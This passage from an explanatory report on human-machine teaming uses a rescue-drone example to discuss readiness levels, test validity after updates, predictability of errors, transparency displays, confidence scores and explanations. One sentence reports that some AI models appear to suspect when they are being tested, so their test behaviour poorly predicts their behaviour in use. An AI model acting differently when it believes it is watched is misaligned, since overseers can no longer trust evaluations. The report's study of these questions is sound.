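We can't turn the 11 closed-lane entries into an error rate, or compare them with how often people make the same mistake, without knowing how many closures the cars handled properly. The regulator didn't need a precise rate to act, because the failure was serious and had come back after a fix. It let the cars stay on ordinary streets, but before they can return to freeways, Waymo has to produce evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

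### Approving a machine in stages

Waymo tested its cars on freeways for years before it carried the public on them. A staged approval process also defines in advance what evidence a machine needs before it can move to the next stage. NASA began developing a scale for this in the 1970s, and its nine "technology readiness levels" are now common in engineering. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the scale is a poor fit for autonomous spacecraft. Engineers can weigh a new battery and measure its power, but they have to judge autonomous software by its decisions, which it makes in circumstances that nobody can fully list. Tests on Earth can't reproduce all the conditions of space either, and a collision in orbit could scatter debris that causes more collisions.

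They therefore propose nine levels of their own for autonomous systems. The table condenses them and applies similar steps to the search drone.

| Level | Evidence for a spacecraft | Similar evidence for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | An idea, then simulations of increasing realism | The software finds people in artificial heat images |
| 4–5 | Tests on a small set of scenarios, then in real time with stand-in vehicles or recorded data | The software finds people in recordings of earlier flights |
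| 6 | Flight-standard code passes tests with normal and abnormal inputs | The drone's own computer copes with good and faulty camera data |
| 7 | A prototype works in orbit or in very similar conditions | The drone finds hidden volunteers on a real hillside |
| 8 | The finished system passes every formal test, including stress tests | The drone passes its full trial, and coordinators can direct it in an exercise |
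| 9 | Several programmes use it successfully and keep monitoring it | Several rescue services have used it and still check its reports |

The scale specifies what kind of test comes next but not how many tests are enough. Level 4, for example, requires a small but "sufficient" number of scenarios. Anyone judging whether the drone has reached level 8 still needs an error rate and a sample size. The published levels would also benefit from another edit, because level 7 repeats level 3's description of the code as an early prototype, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards.

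Alongside these levels, Hobbs and colleagues set out nine levels of trust. At the lowest level, the designer finds the system's performance acceptable. The system then has to satisfy a tester, an operator in a simulator and an operator in real conditions. At level 8, an operator must find its performance acceptable and understandable even in conditions known to cause errors, and at level 9 the whole community of operators must agree.

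It is sensible to keep trust and readiness on separate scales, and useful to make operators watch the machine in conditions where it fails. But universal acceptance is a strange goal, because one coordinator with a good reason to doubt the drone could keep it off the top level, and a demonstration that misled the whole community could put it there.

Between simulator tests and full use, operators can test a machine in real conditions at less risk by letting its software select actions but not carry them out. NASA took this approach with AEGIS, software that chooses targets for scientific observation on Mars. NASA let AEGIS carry out more and more of the planning before allowing it to make an observation. The rescue service could do the same by having the drone report sectors as clear while ground parties still search them all. Each search would add to the service's stock of checked reports.

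Engineers can also simulate the dangerous part of a test. Hobbs and colleagues describe a test in which two real spacecraft fly 50 kilometres apart while their software receives data placing them one kilometre apart, so a bad manoeuvre doesn't cause a collision. The spacecraft fly close together only after this test.

Automatic limits make some live tests safer. During a drive, the software on NASA's Curiosity rover checks the rover's condition eight times a second and stops it if, for instance, it tilts too far. A drone could similarly turn back when the wind is too strong. But such limits work only for dangers the machine can measure. If the drone flies over a walker without detecting him, its instruments give no warning.

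Good early results can tempt people to move on to harder tasks too soon. In field tests of a European Space Agency rover in Chile's Atacama Desert, the operators came to trust the software over several days and gave it increasingly complex tasks. That is reasonable when someone can walk over and rescue the rover. By the arithmetic above, though, a few good days provide very little evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred attempts.

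The US Air Force faces the same question with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semiautonomous drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026 Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, argued that simulations and training exercises were the next step in building operators' trust in the drones. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said (quoted in Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

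Kendall's case is plausible, since pilots can hardly learn in their first battle what a drone does when it loses its radio link. But hours in a simulator produce warranted trust only if the simulated drone fails in the same situations as the real one. If the simulated drone is more reliable, more practice will make pilots more overconfident. Exercises with real aircraft can correct this, especially if the opposing side can try things the designers didn't plan for.

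### When test results do not carry over

A test result is evidence about a particular version of a machine in particular conditions. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude that assurance depends on context and that nobody can provide it once and for all. They want anyone who vouches for an autonomous system to state what the evidence does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in the surroundings. For the drone, that means recording that its trial took place in summer, with volunteers in dry clothes, and that no one knows how well it detects a person under a thin covering of snow.

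Conditions can change too gradually for anyone to notice. A service that tested the drone on its own hills may lend it to a neighbour whose hills have more trees. Coordinators may start sending it out later in the day because it has done well so far. Every flight looks normal, but the trial becomes weaker evidence of how well the drone performs on its current searches.

The machine changes as well. Under NASA's rule for spacecraft hardware, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it, engineers qualify a design once, however many copies they build, as long as the design stays the same. But software rarely stays the same for long. An update to the drone's detector may find more people in the open and fewer among rocks, so the 900 reports in clear weather, which came from the old detector, may not show how well the new one performs. Even an update that improves the drone can make it behave in ways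 the coordinator doesn't expect.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so the technology on the road today may differ from the technology that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo's analysis combines crashes from all its software versions. The company replies that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so much, and that splitting the record would leave too little data in each part.

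Both are right, and the trade-off can't be fully resolved. The whole record gives a precise figure for a mixture of old and new cars, while the record of the latest version alone would be relevant but imprecise. Waymo also argues that the record supports its process for approving new versions, because it tests every version against fixed criteria before release. This is a better argument for continuing to trust its street driving than for trusting a fix to a known fault. The company took corrective action after the freeway failures in May, but its cars were driving into closed lanes again in the autumn.

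Some test results can remain valid after an update. If the update changes only the colours on the coordinator's map, the detector's results still apply, though the service relies on the maker to report truthfully what changed. If it changes the detector, the service can run the new version on recordings of old flights and check whether it still finds the volunteers. Recordings are less useful when an update changes how the drone chooses its route, because the new version might have flown elsewhere and filmed something different. All these tests cover only the machine, so the coordinator and drone also need testing together.

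Some AI models also show signs of suspecting that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests a weaker guide to their behaviour in use.

The rescue service's most practical safeguard may be to control when updates take effect. It can keep flying the version it has tested while the new one processes the same images, without acting on the new version's reports. If the maker forces changes to the detector faster than the service can check about 240 reports, the service will always be using a version it hasn't finished testing.

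## Checking that the leader can predict the machine

A leader who knows a machine's error rate knows how often it will fail but not when. Suppose two drones each make 20 wrong "sector clear" reports in every 1,000. The first is wrong only in fog, which affects 100 of the reports, while the second is wrong at random in any weather. The drones are equally accurate, but the coordinator knows when to step in only with the first, because she can foresee its failures.

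The earlier rule for checking reports and its illustrative figures give a rough value for this difference. If a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and missing a person counts as a loss of 500 minutes, a report is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 1.25%.

| Drone | Wrong reports in 1,000 | Best policy | Minutes spent checking | Loss from errors not caught | Total loss |
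|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only in fog | 20 | Check the 100 foggy reports | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Wrong at random | 20 | Check every report | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Wrong at random, half as often | 10 | Check none | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Even when the random drone makes half as many errors, it costs the team twice as much as the drone that fails in fog.

This advantage disappears if the coordinator can't tell where the fog is, because the first drone's errors will then look random to her too. A tester can measure a drone's reliability without involving the coordinator, but how predictable it is depends on what she knows and can see.

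### Ten challenges for a team player

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) derives ten challenges for machines from what people need from each other when they work together. People must agree to work towards shared goals, an often unspoken agreement that the article calls the Basic Compact. They must be able to predict and direct one another, and they must maintain their common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

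| Challenge | What it could mean in the mountain search |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | The drone alerts the coordinator when it can't do its part |
| 2. Adequate models | The software keeps track of what the ground parties are doing and whether they are in difficulty |
| 3. Predictability | The coordinator knows what the drone will do when cloud arrives, and the software can anticipate where a party will go next |
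| 4. Directability | The coordinator can change the drone's task as conditions change |
| 5. Revealing status and intentions | The map shows where the drone will go next |
| 6. Interpreting signals | The software recognises that a party has stopped because it has found something |
| 7. Goal negotiation | With the battery low, the software offers a choice between finishing the ridge and saving power for the gully |
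| 8. Collaboration | The coordinator can change part of a search plan without starting again |
| 9. Attention management | The software alerts her to a likely person but not to every warm rock |
| 10. Cost control | Working with the drone takes less effort than it saves |

Predictability is central because people can plan their own actions only if they can foresee what their teammates will do. Meeting several of the other challenges also makes a machine more predictable. For example, a machine is easier to predict if it shows what it will do next or has to stay within limits set by its leader.

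People learn to predict their teammates by working with them for a long time, and organisations with high staff turnover use written procedures instead. A rescue service whose volunteers take turns as coordinator will need such procedures for its drone. Klein and colleagues also warn that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable. For example, if the drone's software adjusted to each coordinator's habits, it might not behave as the next coordinator remembered.

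A team has to maintain its common ground even when everyone has the same display. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared screen. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure. In a search, the coordinator may take "ridge searched" to mean that nobody is on the ridge, when the software's message means only that the camera passed over it.

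People predict a machine using a mental model of it, which *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes as a simplified representation used to process new information and make predictions. We often predict colleagues by imagining what we would do in their place, but Klein et al. say this usually works badly with machines. A coordinator who would spot a red jacket at once may expect the drone to spot it too, even though its heat camera doesn't see colour.

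### How people learn where a machine fails

Some patterns of failure are easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers who accepted it gained 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the answer computed for them, for no gain or loss. The researchers made the rule for defects random, so workers could earn money only by learning Marvin's "error boundary", which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

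Each version of the game had 25 workers. Workers scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one simple rule, such as failing on red squares, than when it failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Scores were also generally lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

The researchers then made the errors less consistent. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and on no others. Workers found this harder but still improved with practice. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't. Workers barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice.

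Workers also had less reason to learn the rule in that version. Accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside the rule earned 4 cents when Marvin never failed there, but an average of 1 cent when it failed 15% of the time. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which may have removed some who tried but couldn't find the rule.

This learning can be slow. For one worker, Marvin was failing on small circles. She learned to override it on small red circles, wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, learned to override it on those too, and then made a mistake on a red one again. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 or so rounds, although the rule was simple and she saw the result after every choice. A coordinator may handle only a few searches a year and may never learn that a report was wrong, so the service should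 use the drone's trial results to teach her where it is known to fail.

A leader who knows the weak spots can sometimes avoid them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game with faults deliberately planted in its AI. One fault stopped the AI from attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could draw enemies out of that corner. A coordinator could likewise wait for the fog to lift before sending the drone to the gully.

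The same paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one. This holds only up to a point, because on the figures above, a drone that failed at random but made fewer than 5 errors in 1,000 reports would do better than the one that fails in fog, even if nobody checked its reports.

### When a better version makes the team worse

Knowing where a machine tends to fail can hurt the team if it starts failing elsewhere. Suppose an update halves the first drone's errors from 20 to 10, but all 10 now occur in clear air. The coordinator, who doesn't know this, still checks the 100 foggy reports and accepts the rest. She spends 500 minutes on checks that find nothing and misses all 10 errors, so the team's loss rises from 2,500 minutes to 5,500.

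Bansal and the same colleagues found this effect in companion experiments, also published in 2019. An update that made the AI more accurate could make the team perform worse if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust the AI. The researchers measure an update's "backward compatibility" as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the drone example, that is 970 out of 980, or 99%. An update with a high score can still make the team perform worse, because the remaining 1% may be the reports that nobody checks.

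*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) says that a team's performance eventually returns to its earlier level as users revise their mental models, but warns of serious risks to health and safety in the meantime.

Updating a language model can change which errors it makes. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Newer versions got some cases wrong that older versions had got right, and this happened more often when the instructions made the model work through a fixed series of steps. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in models that marked essays, and all five altered how severely the models marked. Agreement with the reference marks rose in two cases, fell in two and was unclear in the fifth. Neither study measured a team's performance, so they don't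 show how much harm these changes do.

Some users start learning again when they know that the model is different. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found in chat logs that people had settled into regular ways of writing to GPT-3.5, but when they moved to GPT-4, their wording began to vary about as much as a beginner's. These people knew the model was different because they had chosen to switch. A coordinator whose drone updates itself overnight doesn't have that cue, so someone has to tell her what has changed.

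### Language-model agents

If a machine does the same task well one day and badly the next, even a leader with an excellent mental model of it won't know which result to expect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for this inconsistency in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks.

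If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, even the recent ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

Some failures follow patterns that a leader could learn. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 agent runs and found four recurring types of failure. Agents guessed how a database was organised instead of checking, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, were misled by irrelevant data, and made execution errors when the task became demanding. A leader who knows this can watch for missing items, even if she can't predict which run will go wrong.

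A leader would benefit if the agent could forecast its own failures, an ability Rabanser and colleagues call "predictability". They asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on the general assistant tasks, models had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. A leader also needs the forecast before she hands over a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success when asked in advance about 1,140 programming tasks. Those models had to answer without extended reasoning, so newer agents may do better. The leader still needs to make her own forecast.

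There is less evidence about how well people make such forecasts. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared the effects of different patterns of AI error. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

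Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, which could be chance. A participant who cared only about average winnings would bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so these bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, so participants' expectations seem to have changed much less than its performance. Caution about losing money and doubts about their own skill at writing the instructions may each explain part of the gap.

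Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters is how clearly people see what a tool can do, and that the tool needn't resemble a human. People readily rely on calculators, although calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else.

### Correct but unexpected

Unexpected behaviour isn't always a fault. Major Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, a drone in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), he describes supervising one of the programme's aircraft. On the autonomy software's first live flight in one of them, the software had to hold a height and speed and decide which way to turn to stay within an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, so Search ordered the aircraft onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision.

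He still argues that operators shouldn't treat every surprise as a malfunction. Doing so suits software with fixed rules, which should do only what its programmers specified. But when an agent is trained to find its own solutions, its behavior can be "both correct and unexpected". If operators override everything they don't understand, the agent gives the Air Force little more than a remote-controlled drone would. Search wants a manual that teaches operators to expect surprises and judge each on its merits. The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops over a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support work over an area of another shape. Simulations would supply a "heatmap" of the agent's reliability at each task.

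Search's own flight only weakly supports this policy. The only real surprise he describes was a mistake, and he dealt with it by putting the aircraft on a heading he could predict. He also doesn't say how often the agent's surprises were right. Stopping the machine is a sensible habit if nine in ten surprises are faults, but it wastes most of what the machine can do if nine in ten are improvements.

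*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 12 employees of Sonalysts, an American defence contractor, who had military command experience, about what would make them trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. Two said actions that seemed erratic or wrong for the situation would damage their trust, and one said surprise would. These answers seem to contradict Search, but one respondent also wanted an agent's behaviour to be both conventional and novel, as long as it was correct, which is close to his view. The sample is very small, and five of the 12 said they used no autonomous systems. Surprises can also damage trust even when the machine is right, which is a reason to train operators as Search proposes.

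A leader can judge a surprise on its merits only if she has enough time and information. Search himself says that a fighter pilot may be able to send an agent a command only once every five minutes. If the search drone suddenly heads for the gully, the coordinator can let it continue and ask why, because the worst likely result is a wasted battery. If it heads towards a rescue helicopter, she should first send it to a known safe position and then ask why.

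In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, Gillespie argues that the leader must be able to understand the team's responses and accept them as reasonable, even if she didn't expect them. For example, a coordinator who expected the drone to finish before leaving the ridge can accept that it left early if she sees cloud approaching.

This is a useful standard for deciding whether to intervene, but a reasonable action can still be wrong. If the map puts the gully in the wrong place, the drone will fly a sensible route over the wrong ground. A correct action can also look foolish to the coordinator if it depends on a faint heat trace she hasn't seen. She most needs to foresee the range of things the drone might do and when its reports are likely to be wrong, but she doesn't have to predict every turn within those limits.

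### A forecasting test

To test whether a coordinator can predict the drone, the service can give her cases from trials she hasn't seen. She gets only the information she would have during a search, such as the terrain, weather, light and battery level. For each case, she forecasts what the drone will do, for instance finish the sector, switch to another or come home, and gives the probability that its report will be correct. The service then compares her forecasts with what happened.

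A quiz on how the drone works would be easier to run but less informative. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people who won more often with an AI partner also estimated its abilities better. Good players may just be better at both winning and estimating, but the paper also argues that understanding the technology isn't enough and people need to study how the AI behaves.

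The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use to assess agents' confidence in themselves, can also be used to assess the coordinator's forecasts. Each correct report counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between these values and the probabilities she forecast. A perfect score is 0. She can't expect to improve her score by giving a probability she doesn't believe.

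Failures are rare, so the test should include extra ones. Suppose the service picks ten cases in which the drone was right and ten in which it was wrong, and tells the coordinator the split. With the drone that fails only in fog, all ten wrong reports come from fog, as does about one of the ten correct ones. If she forecasts a 100% chance of a correct report in clear air and a 10% chance in fog, she scores about 0.05. Without knowing anything about the drone, she could say 50% every time and score 0.25. With the drone that fails at random, she can't expect to do better than 0.25, however well she knows it.

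A good score on this test shows that she knows where the drone fails, but it doesn't show that she knows how often, because the test contains far more failures than a real search. In ordinary use, only a fifth of this drone's reports in fog are wrong. The service should give her that figure from its trials, since she can hardly learn it from 20 selected cases.

When the service reruns old recordings after an update, the next forecasting test should include the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The leader will predict these cases incorrectly if she expects the new version to behave like the old one.

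If the leader scores badly, experienced coordinators and the maker's engineers can try the same cases. If they do well, she needs training or better information. If they also do badly, more training is unlikely to help, and the service has to check more reports or find a drone that fails so rarely that nobody needs to predict its failures.

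## Choosing what the machine should show its leader

A coordinator who knows how badly the drone searches in fog may still believe a wrong report from the gully if her map doesn't show that fog has reached it.

"Transparency" is the usual word for what she is missing, but it covers at least four kinds of information. A display can show the machine's present state and plan, the reasons for that plan, the projected outcome with its uncertainty, or the conditions in which the machine tends to fail. A maker who promises a transparent drone may mean any of these, and an experiment that supports showing one kind doesn't support showing the others.

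### The three levels of agent transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted the information a machine should show its leader into three levels for the US Army. They started from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which says that people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving its elements, understanding what these mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the Army model, level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them. Level 3 covers the predicted result, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

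| Information | Sample message from the drone (figures illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Level 1: state and plan | "Ridge 60% searched. Now flying to the gully." |
| Level 2: reasons | "Cloud is blocking the heat camera on the ridge. The gully is the nearest clear sector." |
| Level 3: projected outcome | "Gully search should finish 10 to 25 minutes before dark. If cloud arrives first, the lower half will remain unsearched." |
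| General limits | "Wrong 'clear' reports in trials: 5 of 900 in clear weather, 15 of 100 in fog. No trials over snow." |

The model has no separate level for general limits, and Chen and colleagues list past performance under both level 2 and level 3. Keeping general limits separate helps because they come from trials and don't change during a search. The coordinator can learn them beforehand, but she needs the other three kinds of information while the drone is flying.

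In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but a display can skip levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also don't expect transparency to raise trust in every case. If the display shows that a machine is unreliable, its operator should trust it less.

Level 3 is hard to show well because people misread probabilities close to 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight but raises the odds about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. The coordinator's decisions fall in this range: with the checking threshold at a 1.25% chance of error, she should check a report that is 98% certain and accept one that is 99% certain. "Wrong 1 time in 50" and "wrong 1 time in 100" may be easier to tell apart, though researchers disagree about how much such frequencies help.

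Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and pictures over single probabilities. They also advise military designers to describe outcomes as chances of success, because people take bigger risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. Describing outcomes this way suits a choice between two plans better than a "clear" report, where the coordinator has to act on the small chance of error.

The map can show some of the information without words. In a design by Kilgore and Voshell that Chen and colleagues describe, a larger icon marks a vehicle that can reach the target sooner, and a more solid one marks a vehicle better equipped for the task. The operator can quickly see why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle. Another design combined five kinds of evidence about trust in a single icon. Chen and colleagues doubt that operators could remember what all its combinations of colour and position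 mean.

### Evidence from operators of unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues tested three levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants gave orders to a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Everyone completed eight missions at each level. In three of every eight, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the agent's recommendation wrong.

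Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as transparency increased, and their workload and response times did not rise. In earlier experiments, such gains had come with more work and slower responses. The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* also reports both drawbacks under some conditions, so a rescue service shouldn't assume that its coordinators can take in more information without extra work or delay.

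The experiment was probably unusually well suited to displaying reasons, because an operator who knows the commander's intent can notice when the agent's reasons omit it. Similarly, the coordinator can notice when the drone's software picks a sector without considering the walker's habits. But she can't tell from the software's reasons that the camera missed a person.

Uncertainty displays have had mixed effects in this research. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which more transparency raised operators' trust only up to a point, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports a test of a similar interface in which users seemed to find the display less usable when it showed uncertainty, but performed better. A service that chooses the display its coordinators like best might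 therefore choose one they perform less well with.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a machine's estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested such scores with 72 online workers. Each worker used census data to guess whether each of 40 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The worker then chose between that guess and an AI's, gaining 5 cents for a correct final answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the workers also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

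Workers who saw the AI's confidence scores adopted its answers much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Workers who didn't see the scores adopted its answers about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores improved calibration even when workers had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer.

However, the final answers were no more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for the workers alone, and it did better at every level of confidence. Workers could tell from a low score that the AI might be wrong, but their own guesses were no better. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the AI already.

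A warning is therefore useful only if the leader has something better to rely on. The coordinator often does, because a ground party catches 80% of the drone's errors, according to the earlier figures. If fog hides the walker from both the drone's camera and the ground party, the coordinator can only keep the gully on the list of unsearched sectors.

The score also has to separate good reports from bad ones. Suppose the drone from the trials showed "98% certain" on every report. The score would be right on average, but every report would meet the threshold for checking. A second display might show 99.4% in clear weather and 85% in fog, so the coordinator would check only the foggy reports. The table compares the two displays, using the earlier values of 5 minutes for a check and 500 minutes for a missed person.

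| Display | Reports checked | Minutes spent checking | Errors not caught | Total loss in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% on every report | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 7,000 |
| 99.4% in clear weather, 85% in fog | 100 | 500 | 8 | 4,500 |

The second display lets more errors through but saves the ground parties 4,500 minutes, which they can spend on unsearched areas. All this depends on the scores being accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn that many AI models' scores don't match their real error rates, so the service should compare the drone's scores with its trial results before anyone acts on the scores.

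### Explanations

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the scores with a chart showing how much each fact about a person, such as age or occupation, had influenced the AI's answer. The chart improved neither calibration nor accuracy, but the experiment had only nine new participants and could easily have missed a modest effect.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in a much larger study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They noticed that earlier studies in favour of explanations had used AIs far more accurate than their users. In one, people alone detected deceptive reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often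 will raise the team's score, but the AI would still score higher alone.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used AIs about as accurate as the participants. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the recommendation scored 88%, not a significant difference. The other two tasks also showed no significant gain from explanations over confidence alone.

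This flat average combined two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted its advice more readily in both cases. Book reviews were a partial exception, in that explaining a wrong recommendation improved accuracy by 5%. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, which may have taught them to be careful.

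The researchers also tried an "adaptive" display that added the case for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the AI's low-confidence recommendations, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Advice from language models

The AIs in those experiments chose between a few fixed answers. A language model can also produce a fluent argument for its answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with such advice. In the dataset, 400 online workers each answered two law school logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers showed good and bad advice about equally often.

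One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw an argument that left readers to work out the recommended answer.

Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance in cases where a worker had first disagreed with the model. They divided the share of good advice that workers accepted by the share of bad advice that workers accepted. If workers accept 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, for example, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that workers can't tell good advice from bad.

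All three interventions reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but mostly by making people less willing to take any advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. Workers got 36% of those questions right alone and 46% with advice, but would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

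The reminder's success may not last. Each worker saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes. A coordinator who sees "verify this report" under every report will probably stop reading the reminder.

Highlighting has a different weakness. Words appeared in red when the model had given them a probability below about 37%, but a low probability can reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact. If the model divides its probability between "clear" and "empty" in a report on the gully, the display may highlight the chosen word even though the other means the same thing.

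More recent work suggests that uncertainty displays can also change where people look for confirmation. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that the level of detail at which a language model shows its uncertainty affects how people verify its answers. One kind of display shifted people away from outside checks and towards the model and its own cues. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) argues that phrases such as "I'm not sure" motivate people to verify an answer, but some users in the study did so by reading the agent's own explanation. This is a poor check because the explanation may repeat the original mistake.

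Longer explanations can also mislead people. UC Irvine (2025) summarises research led by Mark Steyvers in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Steyvers et al. found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the accuracy of its answers better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result is more hopeful than Bo and colleagues', and it suggests that the wording of the advice may matter more than a label attached to it.

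*AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 recent works and describes a "fluency trap", in which polished explanations raise trust without improving decisions. It also reports exceptions, including a study in which people checked whether a computer had lined up medical images correctly. They did better when the display marked the relevant areas on the images, and their workload did not increase. The marks showed them where to look, so they could judge the evidence for themselves.

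### When an explanation is not the real reason

A language model writes text by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next. If someone asks why it gave an answer, the question and the answer become part of the text it continues, and it writes an explanation that would plausibly follow. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes the calculation behind the answer. Reasoning that the model writes out before answering is a better guide, because it can influence the answer, but factors it doesn't mention can also influence the answer.

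Bo and colleagues' materials show that a persuasive argument is weak evidence that an answer is correct. For each logic question, they had GPT-4o write advice for a correct answer and for an incorrect one, each with a supporting explanation. A reader who sees only one piece of advice can't tell from its fluency whether the answer is correct.

The logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study provide an even clearer case. One of the researchers wrote the explanations with the help of a test-preparation book and no input from the AI, so the explanations could not have described how the AI reached its answers. Yet people who read them did worse when the AI was wrong. Readers therefore can't be counted on to notice that an explanation is unrelated to the process it is supposed to explain.

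Suppose the drone's maker adds a language model that turns the detector's output into sentences. The detector finds no one in the gully, and the screen reads, "Gully clear. The view was unobstructed and the rocks had cooled." The second sentence is evidence if the software based it on the flight track and the camera's temperature readings, but a guess if the language model received only the detector's result. The message looks the same either way, so the service has to ask the maker where each statement comes from.

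The service can also test a stated reason by changing the facts behind it. If the software gives good visibility as the reason for its "clear" reports, engineers can blur a recording and run it again. If the software gives the same report and the same reason, the explanation is wrong. If the report changes, visibility matters, but other factors may matter too.

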